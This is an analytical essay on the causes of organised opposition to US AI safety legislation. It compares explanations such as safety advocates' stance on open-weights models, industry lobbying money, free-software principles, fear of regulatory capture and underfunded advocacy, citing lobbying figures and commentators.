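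As evidence, he cited a version of a libertarian flag, made by accelerationists, that dared the government to "come and take" their GPUs, the chips used for AI. He had also talked to several principled libertarians who had no interest in internet memes but had moved closer to the movement because they too opposed SB 1047. He argued by analogy that people with a grievance don't always organise, since Silicon Valley had quarrelled with the Democrats for a decade before anyone there organised against them.

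The flag is about chips, and SB 1047 didn't require a licence or forbid anyone to publish weights, although many opponents thought it would have that effect. These examples therefore support Ngo's claim about open source less well than they support the broader claim that safety proposals of all kinds gave accelerationists something to rally against. When a commenter asked for more, Ngo replied that "no legible evidence" came to mind. He was relying on impressions from knowing people in both camps, and these may well be accurate, but nobody else can check them.

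Some clear evidence does exist. Alliance for the Future, a non-profit in Washington, published a manifesto in early 2024, apparently a few weeks before the Center for AI Policy released its model bill. The founders wrote that they had "banded together to oppose the escalating panic around AI", and that well-funded activists were calling for "dystopian measures". They opposed new agencies and "licensing schemes", and used Llama 2 to explain why open source matters. The group's *About Us* page lists Guillaume Verdon, a founder of e/acc, as a board member. Its formation is just the step from online movement to organised group that Ngo described, and the founders gave roughly the reason he would expect.

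They also gave other reasons. They accused "legacy players" of trying to regulate newer competitors out of existence, blamed Biden's executive order for political bias in Google's Gemini model, and raised a much older complaint about decades of economic stagnation. The group was also small. Its website lists three board members, two other experts and a former executive director, so it can't account for much of the opposition by itself.

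### What Ngo's critics said

The commenter who pressed Ngo for evidence thought the clash would have come anyway, because accelerationists mainly want AI to advance quickly and like open source because it helps. Most safety advocates don't want AI to advance as fast as possible, so in the commenter's view they could have avoided the conflict only by never proposing a rule that might slow anyone down. Ngo thought this argument was far too weak for such a confident conclusion. He thought Silicon Valley's enthusiasm for innovation would have found some political outlet, but that without a convenient enemy, it might have gone into supporting a politician like Vivek Ramaswamy, who disliked regulation and had no strong views on AI.

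Another commenter believed that e/acc had looked for permanent disagreements with safety advocates from the start. On this view, the advocates would have met much the same opposition, perhaps a little later, unless they had promised that open models would be fine forever. Nobody could have kept that promise for the whole field. Geoffrey Hinton, for example, had compared open release to giving everyone nuclear weapons. A third commenter pointed to environmentalism, which was always going to annoy polluters because it makes them pay for damage.

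More than a year later, a reader reviewing *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* gave it a score of zero. The reviewer accepted Ngo's facts but thought he had badly underestimated how hard polarisation is to avoid. The reviewer argued that Americans divide by party on every prominent issue, so AI safety would become more partisan as it became better known, however politely its advocates behaved. They could have avoided this only by staying obscure, which would have made them unlikely to get laws passed.

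These objections make it very likely that some opposition would have formed anyway, but they don't show that it would have been as large, or as hostile to safety advocates in particular. Ngo's claim was about degree, which neither he nor his critics had a way to measure.

One commenter noted that Ngo's employer, OpenAI, would probably benefit if safety advocates had less influence, but added that Ngo was surely saying what he believed.

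His advice suggests he thought advocates should have designed proposals that would fail in, say, a fifth of the scenarios that worried them, because covering the last fifth provokes a disproportionate reaction. Someone who mainly fears what big companies and governments will build should "basically ignore open-source", he wrote, since worrying about hobbyists is like putting out candles while the house burns. Another reader asked why he equated open source with small groups of hackers when Meta was the largest supplier of open weights. This is a good objection, because in July 2024 a rule for big companies would have covered Meta, and therefore its open weights, unless the drafters made an exception.

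### Money

Companies with money in AI had reasons to oppose frontier rules no matter who proposed them. Meta gives models away partly so that no rival can control a technology Meta depends on, much as Google gave away Android to keep Apple from dominating phones. IBM owns Red Hat, an open-source software company. Venture capitalists want their start-ups to be able to build on cheap models without asking permission.

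The lobbying records show when business interest took off. Tanglis and O'Grady (2026), in *Generative Influence*, a report for the consumer group Public Citizen, searched federal disclosures for lobbyists who mentioned AI, data centres or self-driving vehicles:

| Year | Lobbyists on AI issues | Change from previous year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | 1,269 | −3% |
| 2022 | 1,332 | +5% |
| 2023 | 2,210 | +66% |
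| 2024 | 3,101 | +40% |
| 2025 | 3,570 | +15% |

The number of organisations lobbying on AI also rose by more than 190% in 2023, to 460, according to figures from the watchdog OpenSecrets reported in ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress*.

The timing fits the commercial explanation and nearly every other one. In 2023, ChatGPT's first full year, safety groups proposed low thresholds, Sam Altman called for licensing and Biden signed his order. Most of these lobbyists probably had little interest in frontier licensing. Software and services companies made up only about 30% of the corporate activity in 2025, and the organisations with 30 or more lobbyists on AI issues included Netflix and the drug industry's trade association. Meta had 55, Andreessen Horowitz 42 and IBM 41, but those lobbyists also worked on other subjects. Meta spent $5.8 million on lobbying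 in the second quarter of 2025, more than any other technology company, and Axios (2025) listed children's safety and radio spectrum among the topics.

Reporting on what the lobbyists did is more useful. In 2024 IBM and Meta led a loosely coordinated campaign in Washington, joined by Nvidia, Andreessen Horowitz and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch. They told lawmakers that AI was more a business opportunity than an existential danger, and that strict rules would hand America's lead to China. That April, after months of conversations with IBM and its allies, Representative Jay Obernolte said that requiring licences for frontier AI would be "the wrong path". He later led the FRONTIER Act, which would require audits, so he, at least, seems to have objected to licences more than to regulation.

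Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz stepped up their visits to lawmakers in May 2024, Axios (2024) reported, just as the Senate was starting to turn a report on AI into bills. Lobbyists do this when legislation gets close, so the increase can be explained without any special grievance.

The best evidence for the commercial explanation comes from cryptocurrency. Andreessen Horowitz was among the largest donors to Fairshake, a political fund that helped to unseat Senator Sherrod Brown, a critic of crypto, in 2024. The firm and its allies then used the same method for AI. Fortune (2025) reported that Leading the Future, the fund that later targeted Alex Bores, hoped to repeat Fairshake's success. Transformer's *AI embraces crypto's dirty politics* notes that Josh Vlasto, one of Leading the Future's founders, had been Fairshake's spokesman. AI safety groups had no part in the crypto dispute,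 so the firm could organise against regulation without being provoked by them.

Leading the Future had $125 million by early 2026, much of it from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, according to Sludge (2026). Meta planned to spend $65 million through its own groups. Build American AI, an offshoot of Leading the Future, pays for advertisements favouring federal over state regulation. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) noted that Build American AI doesn't have to name its donors.

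This money came late, since Leading the Future launched in August 2025, two years after the low thresholds were proposed and shortly after the Senate rejected a moratorium on state AI laws. Brockman is also an unlikely donor to a movement in defence of open source, because OpenAI sells mostly closed models. A company that wants one national rule instead of many state ones has an obvious reason to fund the group, whatever it thinks of open weights.

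Ngo could reply that commercial interest explains who paid for the opposition but not why it started when it did, which was the point of his analogy with the Democrats. But the analogy is weaker for AI because the commercial stakes were new. Before 2023, Meta had no Llama to defend, and few start-ups depended on open language models.

### Why Andreessen changed sides

Marc Andreessen has explained his political turn at length, mostly without mentioning safety groups. He had endorsed Democrats for president from Bill Clinton to Hillary Clinton, then backed Donald Trump in the summer of 2024 and gave at least $4.5 million to funds supporting him. In its introduction to an interview with him, The Free Press reported that he thought the election was existential for AI, crypto and start-ups, and that the Biden administration had "seething contempt" for technology.

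Marc Andreessen told the podcaster Joe Rogan that White House meetings about AI in spring 2024 were "the most alarming meetings I've ever been in". He said officials had stated that the government would completely control a few large companies and that there was no point in founding start-ups, according to the Washington Examiner's *Why this tech billionaire left a White House meeting last spring*. That July, he and Ben Horowitz warned that Biden's regulators could crush what they called "Little Tech" (Hetzner, 2024). Horowitz also called the Republican promise to repeal Biden's "dangerous" AI order a good plan, in a conversation quoted in Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI*. Techdirt argues that the two men wanted access and power all along.

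Andreessen's account is a recollection by someone with a political case to make, and it can't explain why he first opposed AI rules, since he had signed the letter against Biden's order months before those meetings. Still, it matters that he blamed the government. If safety groups' hostility to open source had driven him, he would probably have mentioned it when describing the moment that changed his vote. Safety advocates may have persuaded the officials he met, in which case Ngo's explanation would be partly right, though the advocates' effect on him would have been indirect.

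### Belief in open software, and fear of the big companies

Some opponents had no money at stake. Volunteers and non-profits had defended free software for decades, and they were already lobbying over the EU's AI Act before any American safety group published a licensing bill. Their principles sometimes conflicted with Meta's interests. For example, the Open Source Initiative objected to Meta calling Llama 2 open source. People like this would probably have opposed limits on weights whoever proposed them.

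Executives now cite the same history. When Nvidia helped launch the open-weights letter of July 2026, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, compared the dispute to the open-source software movement of the 1980s, according to Fortune (2026). Huang may believe the comparison, but his company sells the chips that run open models, so his support is much weaker evidence for the power of the idea than an unpaid developer's would be.

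Belief explains why these people objected, but one plausible reason they saw a threat in 2023 is that the leading AI companies were calling for licensing. Axios reported in February 2024 that Altman's advocacy was "a red flag for the open-source community" because open-source developers thought licences would shut many of them out. They also complained that supporters of closed models had dominated the discussion in Washington. Microsoft's president had also called for licensing, and critics saw such requests as attempts at regulatory capture.

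On this explanation, safety groups' proposals mattered less than their apparent ties to established companies. The founders of Alliance for the Future complained about activists and established companies in the same document, and a developer who thought the two were working together had no reason to distinguish between them.

However, the big companies' later behaviour should have made their critics less suspicious. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, and Microsoft, in Willison's word, "shepherded" the open-weights letter of 2026. Andreessen Horowitz signed that letter alongside Microsoft but kept opposing state safety laws. Fear of capture by the big companies doesn't seem to explain much of the firm's behaviour after 2024.

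### Could better wording have won them over?

Reviewing the Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill, Zvi argued that the two sides had a "fundamental incompatibility". A safety law for dangerous models has to restrict what people can build and how they can use it, while the point of open weights is that anyone can do whatever they want with them. Most of the requirements he considered basic, such as monitoring a model or shutting it down, are impossible for open models "on a deep philosophical level", and supporters of open weights see this as a virtue, so better drafting can't resolve the conflict.

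That is why he expected the firmest opponents to reject any effective draft. He wrote that someone who believes future AI carries little catastrophic risk should oppose any version of such a bill, because it would impose costs without any benefit.

Zvi's argument seems right about laws that require control over a model after release. But lawmakers can leave those duties out, as California did in SB 53, and then open developers can comply. Mozilla and its partners also asked for particular changes to SB 1047, which would have been pointless if they had considered every rule unacceptable. So the argument fits strict bills and the firmest opponents, but it fits other cases much less well. It also can't explain why Andreessen Horowitz opposed SB 53, which was compatible with open weights. The firm said it objected to state rules and to any regulation of development, so its objections went beyond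 the one Zvi described.

Safety advocates were still under suspicion in August 2026, after most of them had left open weights alone. Astral Codex Ten wrote that some supporters of open weights blamed them for talk of a ban because nobody else had admitted wanting one. The blog called this "a reasonable inference", since nobody can permanently align a model that anyone can retrain. If supporters of open weights can infer hostility from safety advocates' beliefs alone, the advocates can't avoid suspicion by staying silent, which counts against Ngo's argument. But people might not have drawn the inference so readily without the proposals of 2023.

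Astral Codex Ten nevertheless gave advice close to Ngo's. It argued that a campaign against open weights would use up all of the safety movement's political capital "and still fail", and that governments would act on their own after the first serious attack with an open model. The blog admitted that this means accepting some harm in the meantime, possibly including deaths.

### The case for more lobbying

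Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Ngo. In *An Activist View of AI Governance*, a series of posts from 2025, he argued that safety advocates had done too little politics, and that good policy ideas have almost no chance against organised opponents and inertia unless people push for them. By his estimate the field had three governance researchers for every advocate, and he thought the ratio should be reversed. Many promising policies had no one to draft or promote them. He put much of the blame on funders, who mostly employed academic researchers and so undervalued political work.

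The Center for AI Policy shut down in 2025 because it ran out of money. In two years it had held more than 406 meetings with congressional staff and eight briefings, and three offices had accepted its edits to their draft bills. A former employee who wrote about the closure couldn't say whether this work had made much difference.

The same account blames both the group and its funders. The group had hired too quickly and put people in jobs that didn't suit them. Its staff disagreed about strategy, and two members of the founding team left early. Funders had also set a very high bar for supporting advocacy, because they feared that it might lock in bad rules or make AI a partisan issue. The former employee guessed that about $20 million a year went to direct advocacy, out of roughly $800 million spent on AI safety. If these rough figures are close, Leading the Future alone had raised about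 six times as much as the safety movement spent on direct advocacy in a year.

Green-Lowe was raising funds when he began the series, which gave him a reason to conclude that advocates needed more money. Horowitz had made the same complaint about his own side in February 2024. "Shame on us for not being in the conversation enough in the first round," he told Axios, adding that his firm was preparing to make political donations.

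Green-Lowe's diagnosis mainly addresses why safety advocates lost and leaves open why their opponents organised. Both questions bear on what to do next. If Ngo is right, a better-funded campaign for the 2024 model bill would have made more enemies. The former employee answered that AI was entering politics anyway, so the choice was whether careful advocates would be involved when it did.

### What would tell the explanations apart

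The explanations can all be partly true, but they lead to different expectations:

| Explanation | When opposition should grow | Reasons opponents should give | Who should organise it | Response to milder bills |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety advocates' hostility to open source (Ngo) | Soon after their proposals | Safety groups and their plans for open models | Open-source developers and accelerationists | Distrust lingers, then fades if advocates leave open weights alone |
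| Commercial interest | As the money at stake rises, or a bill nears passage | Costs, competition, China | Companies, investors and their lobbyists | Depends on what each bill costs each company |
| Belief in open software | At the first threat to sharing, from any source | Freedom to share and inspect | Non-profits and volunteers | Falls if people can still publish weights |
| Licence requests from AI companies | After May 2023 | Regulatory capture | Start-ups and smaller rivals | Falls when the companies stop asking |
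| Incompatible aims (Zvi) | Whenever a bill requires control after release | Duties that open developers can't meet | People who publish weights | Falls only if the bill drops those duties |
| Too little advocacy (Green-Lowe) | No clear prediction | No clear prediction | Whoever has the most money and staff | Opponents defeat mild bills too, unless advocates match them |

Dates alone are weak evidence of what caused the opposition, because many possible causes appeared within a few months of each other in 2023. People may also hide their motives in public statements. An investor who wants to protect profits may talk about freedom and China, and a developer who distrusts safety groups may think it wiser to criticise a bill's wording.

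Private records from before the public campaigns would be far better evidence. Emails from the people who drafted Andreessen Horowitz's letter to Biden, or who founded Alliance for the Future, might show whether they were sharing the Center for AI Safety's thresholds, Altman's testimony or the text of the order. A list of Alliance for the Future's early donors would show whether developers or investors helped start it.

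Lobbyists describe their work in their own words on federal disclosure forms, so researchers could test this now by repeating Tanglis and O'Grady's search for "open source", "model weights" and "licensing", quarter by quarter. A jump in mentions in late 2023 would point towards the order, and one in the summer of 2023 towards the licensing proposals, though researchers would need to read the wording of the filings to separate the safety groups' requests from OpenAI's.

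Interviews could help with the individual developers, who file no forms. Before mentioning any proposal, the interviewer would need to ask what first made them object, then check the answer against what they posted at the time. Ngo's explanation would look much stronger if many had old posts about the 70% MMLU threshold, and doubtful if most had never heard of the Center for AI Policy until SB 1047.
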